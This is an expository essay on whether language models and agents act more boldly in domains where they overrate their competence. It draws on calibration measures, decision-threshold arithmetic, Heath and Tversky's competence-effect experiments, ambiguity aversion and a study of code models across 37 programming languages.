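# Do AI Systems Act More Boldly in Domains Where They Overrate Their Competence?

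## What does it mean for a model to overrate itself and to act boldly?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An agent is a system that lets such a model also take actions, such as running code, searching the web, sending an email, or placing an order. Both have to choose whether to attempt an answer or a task or leave it alone, as people do in exams and at work. The sensible choice depends on how likely success is, and models often misjudge that likelihood, by more in some subjects than in others. The question is whether they also act more readily in the subjects where they misjudge it most.

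The question comes from research on people. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) proposed that people who judge two bets equally likely to win prefer the one in a field they know well. This is called the competence effect. No published experiment seems to have given language models the same choice across several subjects. An answer for models therefore has to combine related results, which requires "overrate" and "boldly" to keep the same meaning throughout.

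### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A domain is a subject or a kind of task, such as law, Python programming or football. Confidence is the probability a model gives, in some form, that its answer is right or its attempt will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) points out that most research has looked at confidence in finished answers. But deciding whether to begin a task that takes substantial resources requires estimating the chance of success beforehand.

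Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write the condition as Pr(correct | confidence = t) = t for every t between 0 and 1. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

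A model overrates itself in a domain when its average confidence on questions in that domain is higher than its accuracy on them, and the difference is its overconfidence. Both confidence and accuracy have to be measured within the domain. If a model has 80% confidence in both Python and law but gets 95% of the Python questions and 65% of the law questions right, its overconfidence over an equal mix of the two is zero, yet it overrates itself in law by 15 percentage points.

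Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe an extreme case in which a respondent puts 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. This respondent has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration. Anyone who knew of this habit could use the confidence values to filter out every error, but a rule such as "go ahead above 90%" would let all the errors through. Servajean and Servajean also warn that measures like AUROC depend on skill at the task, so a higher value in one domain does not necessarily mean better self-assessment there.

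Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares. The simplest is stated confidence, a number or phrase that the model writes on request. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had models choose among ten classes ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its answer. In one variant, the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use this variant as their baseline in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

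The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how much its answers agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a technique called semantic entropy, which first groups the answers by meaning, since the same answer can be worded in many ways. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time.

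Different ways of measuring confidence can give very different figures for the same answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and measured the token probabilities of those answers after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. The bare-question figure was below the models' accuracy in 18 of 20 settings, while the figure from the longer prompt was above it in all 20. Yet the two had nearly the same expected calibration error (0.309 and 0.308), a common score that averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but ignores its direction. A finding that a model overrates itself should therefore be reported with the method used to measure confidence, and calibration error alone does not show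 whether the model overrates or underrates itself.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4's answer probabilities became less well calibrated after post-training with human feedback. Results for a model before post-training may therefore not carry over to the version people use.

### When it pays to act

A system abstains when it declines to answer or act, or hands the decision to someone else. Boldness is how readily a system takes an uncertain action when a safer option is available. How bold a system should be depends on the stakes.

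Suppose success earns 1 point, failure costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If a system's confidence c is accurate, acting brings in c points on average from the successes and loses (1 − c)L from the failures. Acting is at least as good as abstaining when

c − (1 − c)L ≥ 0, or c(1 + L) ≥ L, or c ≥ L/(1 + L).

The last expression, L/(1 + L), is the decision threshold, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive in this form in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* When failure does as much harm as success does good (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 at L = 3, 0.9 at L = 9 and 0.99 at L = 99. An agent that might delete a customer's database should therefore require a higher probability of success before acting than one that might waste ten minutes.

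When L = 0, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making. Most exams are scored this way, as are most benchmarks that developers use to compare language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring rewards bluffing. They propose stating a threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is the same formula solved for L. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Terven and colleagues give 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, which changes the scale but keeps the threshold at t. They credit Chow's older work with formalising the trade-off between errors and refusals.

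The formula assumes that a system maximises its average points and that abstaining earns 0. A cautious system may abstain even when the odds are known, as in a lottery. Willingness to accept uncertain outcomes at known odds is risk appetite, which is distinct from confidence. If handing a task to a person yields V points on average, the threshold becomes (L + V)/(1 + L). A model that defers more often in medicine than in trivia may simply have better help available there, or face heavier penalties, so a comparison of boldness between domains has to hold the payoffs fixed.

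A measure of boldness also has to account for how much a model knows. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of tasks a system attempts, but a model that knows more should attempt more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a test of 6,000 factual questions from six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model did not get fully right that it answered wrongly, rather than answering partly correctly or abstaining. In November 2025, GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively. The two models knew about the same amount, but GPT-5 guessed more readily. The benchmark's main score gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so L = 1, and the prompt instructs models to answer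 only if confident.

### Three explanations for too much boldness

A decision to act depends on an estimate and a rule for using it. In a study of human memory, *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) separate monitoring, which is judging whether a remembered answer is right, from control, which is deciding whether to volunteer it. In their experiments, some participants would lose all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. They gave fewer right answers than people facing milder penalties, but a larger share of the answers they gave was right, and a quarter of these participants made no mistakes.

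Kumaran and colleagues carry the scheme over to language models. In their account a model first produces an answer with some confidence attached, and a second stage compares that confidence with a threshold. The comparison has some slack in it, so the chance of acting climbs along an S-shaped curve as confidence rises. With a separate threshold for each domain d, the curve is

probability of acting = σ(k(c − T_d)).

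Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. T_d is the confidence at which the system acts half the time in domain d, and k measures how sharply action responds to confidence. When a model acts too readily in some domain, the cause can be c, T_d or k.

A model may require the same level of confidence before acting in every domain, but reach it more often where its confidence is inflated. Its decisions would then be sound if its estimates were accurate. Barkan and colleagues found something close to this when they offered models programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

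Alternatively, the threshold may be lower in familiar domains, which would be the competence effect in the strict sense. A model with a confidence of 0.70 on two tasks might then act on the one in Python but not the one in maritime law. Even a perfectly calibrated model could show this effect, since it doesn't depend on overconfidence. "Familiar" has a less clear meaning for a model than for a person. A researcher could measure familiarity by the amount of training text on a subject or by the model's own rating of its knowledge, and these measures may differ.

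Or action may not depend on confidence at all, in which case k is near zero. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points and saw almost no change in how often models answered, even at penalties where the best policy was to abstain often. Hu and colleagues consider a similar case in medical diagnosis, where a model may express low confidence and still answer because its decision policy favours answering. Wang's result doesn't quite prove that the models' actions were unrelated to their confidence, because a model that used the same low confidence threshold at every penalty would also show no change, yet still abstain on its least confident answers.

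If a model attempts more tasks in law than in football, any of these three explanations could account for it, as could a mixture of them. Experiments can help tell them apart. Comparing tasks from different domains at equal confidence and equal stakes can show whether the model's threshold for acting changes with familiarity. Comparing tasks within one domain in which the model's confidence differs shows whether confidence affects the decision at all.

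### A worked example with two domains

A model that follows the threshold formula exactly might have a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.85 in domain A, and a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.40 in domain B. It would then overrate itself by 0.05 in A and by 0.30 in B. For now, this example assumes that the model is equally confident on every task within a domain.

| Loss L | Threshold | Domain | Does the model act? | Payoff per attempt implied by confidence | Payoff it gets |
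|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | A | yes | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | B | no | −0.20 | 0 (no attempt) |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | A | yes | +0.75 | +0.625 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | B | yes | +0.25 | −0.50 |

At L = 3 the model acts only in A, although it overrates itself far more in B. The misjudgement in B does no harm because the model's inflated confidence of 0.70 is still below the threshold of 0.75. When the loss from a failure drops to 1.5, the threshold drops to 0.60 and the model starts to act in B as well. Its confidence there implies an average gain of 0.25 per attempt, but it actually loses an average of 0.50, so the smaller loss per failure leaves it worse off.

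An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth (1 + L)p − L on average, so the payoff implied by a model's confidence exceeds the real one by (1 + L) times its overconfidence. At L = 1.5, the excess is 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75 points in B and 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 points in A. Boldness depends on the level of confidence, but the domain where a model is most confident need not be the one where its confidence most exceeds its accuracy, and the harm depends on that gap.

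The gap causes a net loss when the threshold is above the model's accuracy but no higher than its confidence. In B this happens for any L between about 0.67 and 2.33, and in A between about 5.67 and 9. Even a small gap can therefore cause a loss when the penalty for failure is large. At L = 7, the model still acts in A and loses 0.20 per attempt.

A model's confidence varies across the tasks in a domain, so discrimination also matters. Suppose half the tasks in B carry confidence 0.90 and half 0.50, which leaves the average at 0.70. At L = 3 the model no longer avoids all of B, but attempts the half at 0.90. If its accuracy is 0.70 on that half and 0.10 on the other, it loses an average of 0.20 per attempt. If its confidence carries no information and its accuracy is 0.40 on both halves, it loses 1.40 per attempt. The second loss is seven times the first, even though average confidence and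 average accuracy across B are the same in both cases.

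## Do people bet more where they feel competent?

Research on how people bet under uncertainty often starts from a thought experiment with two boxes of coloured balls. One box holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each. The player bets on a colour, draws one ball without looking, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either box, but they would rather draw from the box with the known contents, whichever colour wins.

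Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), pointed out that no assignment of probabilities fits these choices. If people always backed the event they thought likelier, their choices would imply

P(red, known box) > P(red, unknown box) and

P(black, known box) > P(black, unknown box).

In each box the two probabilities add up to 1, so adding the two lines gives 1 > 1. The choices must therefore depend on something other than how likely a win seems. The usual name for this is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Ellsberg collected the answers under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions" and reported that a small minority preferred the unknown box.

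People vary a good deal in how averse they are to ambiguity, or unknown odds. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third. The other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds, so a person could avoid the unknown odds by holding equal amounts of both. On average, participants were only mildly averse to ambiguity. A model that allows for ambiguity aversion better described 43% of them, while a model in which people act on a single set of probabilities better described another 45%.

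Guessing the colour of a ball takes no knowledge, though, and most everyday bets depend on judgement. A football fan's estimate that a team has a 70% chance of winning is vaguer than a lottery's known 70% chance, so ambiguity aversion should make the fan prefer to bet on the lottery. Heath and Tversky cited older work that cast doubt on this. In an experiment by Howell, players chose between games that combined a dart throw with a roulette spin, in different mixtures but with the same overall chance of winning. The players knew the wheel's odds but not their own hit rate, yet 87% of their choices favoured skill over chance.

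### How the matched bet works

Heath and Tversky used "competence" to mean what a person knows relative to what there is to know. So reminding people of facts that others know and they don't can make them feel less competent, even though they know as much as before.

Testing for the competence effect requires two bets that the participant considers equally likely to win, so Heath and Tversky used matched bets. Participants first picked one of four answers to a question on a subject such as history or geography, then rated their confidence from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. A participant who said 75% could try to win $1.50 either by betting that the answer was right or by drawing a chip from a bag of 100 numbered chips and winning if the number was 75 or lower. Participants knew beforehand that their ratings would be used in a game for money, and that both overconfidence and underconfidence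 would reduce their earnings.

People who care only about the odds have no reason to prefer either option, so their choices should split about evenly at every level of confidence. People who dislike ambiguity should always take the lottery. Heath and Tversky expected the share who bet on their own answer to rise with confidence, since people tend to be more confident where they know more.

Participants bet on their own answers more often when they were more confident, even though the alternative was a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. Among 26 students who played for money, 29% of choices went to the participant's own answer when confidence was 50% or lower, 42% when it was between 50% and 75%, and 55% when it was 75% or higher. Among 29 unpaid students, the shares were 22%, 43% and 69%. In a repeat of the experiment, the lottery's chance of winning was slightly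 higher or lower than the stated confidence. At 75% confidence, participants still chose their own answer in 70% of responses when the lottery had a 6% higher chance of winning. At 50% confidence, they had a much weaker preference for the lottery, choosing it in 52% of responses when its chance of winning was 6% lower.

People seem to be drawn to backing their own judgement rather than to the subject itself. On half the questions, participants chose between betting that their answer was wrong and a lottery with the corresponding odds. They bet against themselves only 40.5% of the time, and this rate did not vary systematically with their confidence. Heath and Tversky acknowledge that people may instead dislike betting on "one of the other three answers" because it is more complicated than betting on a single answer.

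The matched bet removes the level of confidence as an explanation for the choice. An overconfident participant who says 75% is also offered a lottery with a 75% chance of winning, so inflated confidence improves the alternative too. Any remaining preference must therefore come from the threshold T_d in the earlier curve, not from c.

For a prize of 1, the lottery pays c on average, where c is the participant's confidence, and betting on their own answer pays a, their accuracy. Preferring their own answer therefore costs them c − a per bet on average, which is their overconfidence, and a well-calibrated person would lose nothing. The paid students had an average confidence of 60% and got 47% of the questions right, so betting on every answer would have lowered their average chance of winning by 13 percentage points. The students as a whole were reasonably calibrated at low confidence but clearly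 overconfident at high confidence, where they preferred to bet on their own answers.

### Separating knowledge from the odds

With general-knowledge questions, people who are more confident also tend to know more, so the rising share could have come from the way people treat high probabilities. Heath and Tversky therefore asked participants to rate their knowledge separately. In one experiment, students predicted football games over five weeks, and in another, 100 volunteers at the 1988 Republican convention judged whether George Bush would carry each of 13 states. In both groups, participants with the same confidence bet on their own prediction more often when they rated their knowledge as high. Bets on their own judgement won less often than bets on chance, at 64% versus 73% for football and 78% versus 80% for the election.

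Long shots are a better test of whether feeling knowledgeable matters, because someone can know a great deal about films and still think their best guess for the next Oscar will probably be wrong. Heath and Tversky asked 108 students to make open-ended predictions. When students gave their guess less than a 50% chance, they preferred it to the matched lottery 61% of the time if they rated their knowledge as high and 36% of the time if they rated it as low. At 50% and above, the shares were 69% and 58%. So feeling knowledgeable made more difference when students thought their guess was unlikely to be right.

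These experiments all depend on people reporting their confidence accurately. Participants may have felt surer in familiar subjects than they admitted, and chosen their own prediction because it seemed the better bet. Heath and Tversky reply that understating the odds in familiar subjects would make people look less overconfident there, but they found the opposite. Their reply isn't conclusive, because people who report too much confidence could privately feel even more.

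Their pricing experiment is a better test because nobody had to state a probability. Sixty-eight students named the lowest sum they would accept in place of a bet that paid $15 if a given proposition was true. Some students priced a bet that the air distance between New York and San Francisco is more than 2,500 miles, and others priced a bet that it is less. The probabilities people assign to the two propositions add up to 100%, so people who value bets at their expected payoff should price the two bets at $15 in total, or $7.50 on average.

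Over 12 such pairs, the average price was $7.12 for bets on familiar subjects, nearly 20% more than the $5.96 for unfamiliar ones such as the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. For two opposite bets on the share of undergraduates living on campus, the median prices were $7.50 and $10 for Stanford, where the students were enrolled, and $3 and $7 for the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Both Stanford bets were priced higher than both Nevada bets, even though no belief about the two universities could make both Stanford bets more likely to win than both Nevada bets.

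The students valued a coin toss for the same $15 at $7, almost as much as a bet on a familiar proposition. So the competence effect in this experiment was mostly a reluctance to bet on unfamiliar matters, with hardly any added preference for familiar ones.

Holding the odds equal through instructions is difficult. Heath and Tversky gave people an estimate of 1% for the chance that a product was defective, and told some of them that they felt confident about the estimate's precision and others that they felt considerable uncertainty. In the first group, 45% expected their next estimate to be higher, compared with 75% in the second. Telling people that they felt unsure had also changed the odds they perceived. An experiment that creates a feeling of ignorance through wording alone can therefore produce what looks like a competence effect when people are only responding to different odds.

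### Overconfidence in the stronger subject

One of Heath and Tversky's experiments bears directly on whether people act more boldly where they overrate themselves. They asked 110 psychology students to rate their knowledge of politics and of football, and invited those who rated themselves above the midpoint in one and below it in the other. Of the 23 who took part, 12 had rated themselves higher in politics and 11 in football. Each predicted the winners of 20 football games and of 20 states in the 1988 presidential election, and stated their confidence in each prediction. A scoring rule rewarded honest estimates.

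In a later session, each student ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning. One was on a prediction in the student's strong subject, one on a prediction in the weak subject, and one on a lottery. The students played 80% of their first choices and 20% of their second choices for real.

| Bet | Mean rank (1 is best) | Times ranked first, out of 345 | Share of bets that would have won |
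|---|---|---|---|
| Strong subject | 1.64 | 192 | 60% |
| Lottery | 2.12 | 74 | 69% |
| Weak subject | 2.23 | 79 | 64% |

The students ranked the strong subject first more often than the other two options combined, and it would have won least often. Because all three bets in a set had the same stated chance, the lottery's 69% is also the average confidence of the predictions in both subjects. The students therefore overrated themselves by about 9 percentage points in their strong subject and about 5 in their weak one. Heath and Tversky put the cost of betting on the strong subject at 15% of expected earnings. (Nine points out of 69 is 13%; their figure seems to take the 60% as its base.)

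Here people were mainly drawn to bets on their strong subject. They ranked the weak subject and the lottery first about equally often, and the mean ranks of the two were close. Preferences hardly changed with the level of confidence, except that the lottery became the favourite at 100%, where it was a sure thing. When the bets were clearly labelled as coming from a strong or weak subject, the label seems to have mattered more than the stated odds.

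Politics was the strong subject for about half the students and football for the other half, so the result can't easily be explained by football being harder to predict. But the measurement of overconfidence rests on 20 games and 20 states, and election results in different states tend to move together, so the predictions provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated predictions would. The students' overconfidence also need not have caused their preference for betting on themselves, because they preferred it even to the matched lottery, which gave them a chance of winning as high as their inflated confidence.

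In ordinary decisions, where no one offers a matched lottery, overconfidence and the competence effect add up. Graham, Harvey and Huang, in *Investor Competence, Trading Frequency, and Home Bias*, describe a bettor who picks football winners 65% of the time but believes the figure is 75%. Because of the competence effect, this bettor would rather bet on a football pick than on a draw from an urn in which 75 of 100 balls win.

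### Credit and blame, or habit?

Heath and Tversky thought the main cause was the credit or blame people get for an outcome. Self-declared football experts who pick the winner can take credit for knowing the game, and if their team loses they can call the result an upset. People who know little about football get no credit for a lucky guess and look ignorant after a wrong one. Lottery bets fall in between because luck earns people little praise or blame. This explanation fits the order in which the 23 students ranked their bets.

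Two other findings are consistent with this. Heath and Tversky offered 184 people $5 for guessing whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall tomorrow, or whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. Both guesses are equally vague, but 67% preferred to guess about tomorrow. Other people can already know yesterday's result, so a wrong guess about it is more embarrassing. Heath and Tversky also cite an experiment by Curley, Yates and Abrams in which people avoided the unknown box more strongly when they expected others to see its contents.

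Their other explanation is habit. People generally do better in situations they understand, so a lifetime of experience may teach them to prefer such situations. They would then keep that preference even when a bet on a familiar subject offers no better odds. None of the five experiments separates habit from credit and blame, because none varies who will see the result or how much experience a person has had with the bets. *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* adds a third explanation, which is that a bet draws attention to an unanswered question. People avoid the bet when the question is unpleasant to think about and may seek it out when the question is enjoyable to think about, as it might be for a football fan.

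Credit and blame could affect a language model's choices only if something played the role that pride and embarrassment play in people. Training might supply it. Suppose that, in some domains more than others, human raters gave extra marks for right answers that sounded expert and forgave wrong ones as reasonable mistakes. Two attempts with the same chance of success would then earn different rewards in different domains. A model trained on those rewards could come to prefer the domains with more generous raters, without feeling anything. This is a conjecture, and it would need evidence that raters treat domains differently.

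The explanation from habit requires fewer assumptions. A model that learns from feedback will tend to succeed more often on the kinds of task its training covered well. If training teaches it to attempt tasks that look familiar, rather than tasks it is likely to succeed at, it could keep favoring familiar tasks even where they have no advantage. Models also learn from human writing, so they might imitate the human preference without either mechanism.

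Each possibility suggests a different experiment. If the preference comes from credit and blame, it should change when the context suggests a different judge or none. If it comes from habit, it should depend on the model's training history, and further training on familiar tasks should weaken it if the model fails at them as often as at unfamiliar ones.

### Does the effect need a comparison?

The experiment with the 23 students presented strong and weak subjects side by side, which may have affected the results. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) proposed the comparative ignorance hypothesis, which holds that people avoid unknown odds mainly when something reminds them that they could know more, such as a clearer bet or a better-informed person. In one of their studies, 141 Stanford students named the most they would pay for a bet on a draw of poker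 chips that could win $100. Students who priced both bets offered an average of $24.34 for the bag with known contents and $14.85 for the bag with unknown contents. The preference for known odds disappeared when separate groups each priced one bag, with averages of $17.94 for the known bag and $18.42 for the unknown one.

Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, couldn't reproduce the second half of this result. They gave 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University questionnaires about a $55 prize. Some students started with the known bag and others with the unknown one, so their first answers came before any comparison. In one pair of groups, the average first prices were $15.33 for the known bag and $5.42 for the unknown one. In another, they were $13.65 and $6.40. Leaving out students who gave inconsistent answers made little difference. Arlo-Costa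 and Helzner also cite a study by Chow and Sarin in which people still preferred known odds when they saw only one kind of bet.

The failed replication has weaknesses. It assigned whole classes rather than individual students to each group, and the groups averaged only about 24 people. The questionnaire also went on to describe mixtures of the two bags, so students who read ahead could have made the comparison. Defenders of comparative ignorance can also reply that people may think of the clearer bet even when nobody shows it to them. But that reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because defenders could then attribute any ambiguity aversion among people shown only one bet to a comparison they made in their heads. It seems safest to conclude that a side-by-side comparison can increase ambiguity aversion, and that removing the comparison doesn't reliably eliminate it.

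Secrecy may also be part of the explanation. In *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief* (2004), Wakker uses the term source preference for cases where people prefer one source of uncertainty to another despite holding the same beliefs about both. Examples include the competence effect and the preference for Ellsberg's known box. Wakker suggests that people may avoid the unknown box because someone is deliberately withholding its contents, not because they lack the information as such. Nobody is hiding the result of next week's football game, so people may treat a bet on it differently for that reason alone.

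Heath and Tversky's students either ranked familiar and unfamiliar bets together or saw both kinds in one session. A person or model that faces one task at a time might show a smaller effect, so an experiment that only presents both kinds together, or only presents one task at a time, could mislead.

### Competence, control and ambiguity

A bet on one's own answer differs from a lottery in that the odds are vaguer, the subject may be familiar, and the outcome depends on the person's own performance. People may like this control over the outcome whether or not they are good at the task. Goodie and Young (2007), in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, distinguish control, which requires only that skill can affect the outcome, from competence, which requires that the participant has the skill.

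*Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion* (Klein, Cerully and colleagues, 2010) describes three experiments designed to separate these features. In the first, 47 students imagined choosing between a lottery with a 70% chance of winning $100 and a quiz on pop culture, a subject in which students like them rated themselves above average. The computer would pick either an easy set of questions, which 90% of students could answer in full, or a hard set, which 50% could, so the average was also 70%. Seventy per cent of the participants chose the lottery. Feeling competent apparently didn't make up for odds that depended on which set came up, but the experiment had no quiz with clear odds for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the reluctance was due to the ambiguity.

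The second experiment offered real $5 prizes. After ten knowledge tests, 153 students received invented scores that averaged 60%, then chose one of three games. Of these students, 58% chose a game with one question from each test, which they would win by getting 60% right. Another 26% chose a version in which the computer drew questions unevenly from the tests, so the chance of success could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Only 15% chose a game of pure chance with unclear odds. The students thus preferred games that depended on their ability, especially when the odds were clear.

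When the students chose for somebody else with the same scores, the shares were similar, at 23%, 56% and 22%. If personal pride explained the preference for games of ability, that preference should have weakened more. But the experimenter had told the students that their chances in the most popular game were high, so they may have picked it only because it looked like the best bet. Unlike Heath and Tversky, Klein and colleagues didn't match the odds to what each participant believed.

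The third experiment let 250 students choose between a game of chance and two games that depended on how well they spotted spelling errors. 63% chose a game of ability, slightly less than the 67% expected if they had chosen among the three games at random. Klein and colleagues count this in favour of the competence hypothesis but concede that the pattern could have arisen by chance. The result on ambiguity is clearer. Of the students who chose a game of ability, 109 wanted to compete against the average score of all previous participants and 48 against the score of one unknown person.

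Students who expected to have done well at spelling were also more likely to choose a game of ability. Klein and colleagues note that this fits poorly with the strict form of the competence hypothesis, in which the preference does not depend on the judged odds of success. Part of the apparent preference for familiar tasks may simply come from expecting a better chance of success.

A liking for control also makes it harder to measure people's beliefs with bets. Experimenters sometimes measure a person's confidence by finding the lottery odds at which the person is indifferent between the lottery and a bet on their own performance. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* warns that people who enjoy betting on themselves will hold out for better lottery odds, so the method overstates their confidence. Heath and Tversky made the broader point that choices between bets can't reveal beliefs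 if something besides the perceived odds affects the choices.

### Investors who feel competent

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mainly from investors. *Investor Competence, Trading Frequency, and Home Bias* (Graham, Harvey and Huang, 2009) reports that people who feel competent as investors trade more often and spread their money more widely across countries. Its explanation for the frequent trading is that overconfident investors tend to see themselves as more competent, which makes them more willing to act on their beliefs.

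Graham and colleagues explain in an earlier draft how they arrived at this. They used telephone surveys of investors by the bank UBS and the polling company Gallup. In a 1996 survey, people rated how comfortable they felt about their ability to understand investments, on a scale from 1 to 5. The surveys that covered trading and foreign assets came years later and didn't include this question. Graham and colleagues therefore estimated how feelings of competence varied with gender, education, age and income in 1996, and used the result to predict a score for each person in the later surveys. Of those with a predicted score above 4, 45% traded at least once a month, compared with 27% of the others, and 46% held foreign assets, compared with 32% of the others.

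In the draft, Graham and colleagues also measure one kind of overconfidence, which is how far investors expected their own portfolio to beat the stock market over the next year. The average investor expected to beat it by 3.2 percentage points. Investors who expected a larger margin traded more, but predicted competence was still strongly related to trading after controlling for this expectation.

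The predicted score is a weakness because it combines gender, education, age and income, and anything else that goes with those traits could produce the same pattern. Educated people with high incomes, for example, may have more money to invest or better access to foreign markets. The surveys also didn't hold the odds equal, so some investors may have traded often because they expected a larger gain from each trade, which would be ordinary confidence and not the competence effect. Finally, the comparison is between different people in a single domain, so it can't show whether the same investor would act more boldly in shares than in a less familiar market.

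## In which domains do models overrate themselves?

The investor surveys compared different people in one domain, but a study of language models can put thousands of questions from many domains to the same model. The widest comparison of this kind is *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which treats each of 37 programming languages as a domain and checks the confidence of six models against their accuracy. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are bad at something to overestimate themselves the most.

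### Thirty-seven programming languages

The six models ranged from small ones such as Mistral and Phi-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They answered multiple-choice questions about syntax and about understanding, writing and repairing code. Most programming languages had 1,000 questions, but some rare ones had far fewer, such as Ceylon with 90 and Ada with 118. With 90 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

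The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, the model compared two questions and picked the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each question using Elo and TrueSkill, two rating systems for competitive games, treating each comparison as a match that the preferred question won. They then rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, and averaged them within each language.

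Models overrated themselves most in programming languages where they performed badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript they were better calibrated or even underconfident. The study plots these results as curves and gives no confidence or accuracy figures for each language, so the gap between the two is hard to quantify. The smallest models overrated themselves in almost every language, which made the differences between languages less visible.

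To test the role of rarity, the researchers used three popularity rankings of programming languages. The rank correlations were 0.80, 0.68 and 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers present these as evidence that models are more overconfident in rarer languages, but the figures relate rarity to confidence, not to the gap between confidence and accuracy. Confidence could closely follow a popularity ranking even if that gap did not.

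The study's main correlations have a more serious problem. They relate accuracy to absolute confidence minus relative confidence, and the rank correlation is 0.775, so the difference tends to be larger where models do better. One passage therefore concludes that models overestimate themselves more in domains where they perform better, which is the opposite of what the abstract and the curves show.

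The contradiction arises because overconfidence is absolute confidence minus accuracy, not absolute minus relative confidence. A relative score of 0.5 places a question halfway between the model's least and most favoured questions, and doesn't mean a 50% chance of being right. Suppose a model gets 80% of Python questions right, with an absolute confidence of 0.85 and a relative confidence of 0.50. In Prolog it gets 40% right, with an absolute confidence of 0.75 and a relative confidence of 0.60. Absolute minus relative confidence is 0.35 in Python and 0.15 in Prolog, which makes Python look worse. But the model is more overconfident in Prolog, where its absolute confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.35, compared with 0.05 in Python.

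The table with these correlations also mistakenly lists the same correlations and p-values for the 37 languages as for the six models. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong.) The table gives a p-value of about 0.00000002, but six models can be ranked in only 720 ways, so even perfect agreement between two rankings would have a p-value of 2/720, or about 0.003.

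The results for specialised models depend on the same measure. The researchers further trained models on either one of eight languages or all eight. The rank correlation was 0.775 before this training, 0.831 after training on all eight languages and 0.921 after training on one. The increase means only that the difference between the two kinds of confidence followed accuracy more closely, though the researchers interpret it as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect. The increase doesn't show whether training a model on Prolog makes it overrate itself more in Prolog.

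It seems safe to conclude from the curves that accuracy falls further than stated confidence from common to rare languages, so these models overrated themselves more in the rare ones. The correlations can't be used to measure how strong this tendency is.

### How regression to the mean could produce the pattern

A model doesn't need any special blind spot for rare languages to produce these results. Suppose its average accuracy across all domains is m, and its confidence in a domain with accuracy A is

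C = m + b(A − m).

Here b measures how far confidence responds to differences in accuracy. The model's overconfidence in that domain is then

C − A = (1 − b)(m − A).

If b is less than 1, the model overrates itself in every domain where its accuracy is below its average and underrates itself wherever its accuracy is above it. For example, with m = 0.70 and b = 0.5, its confidence is 0.55 in a domain where its accuracy is 0.40, and 0.80 in one where its accuracy is 0.90. It is overconfident by 0.15 in the hard domain and underconfident by 0.10 in the easy one, even though it is calibrated on average.

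It makes sense for b to be below 1, because a model has only imperfect clues about how hard a domain is for it, and the best estimate from imperfect clues stays close to the average. This is regression to the mean. Psychologists call the resulting pattern the hard-easy effect, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes regression to the mean as the simplest explanation for it in people.

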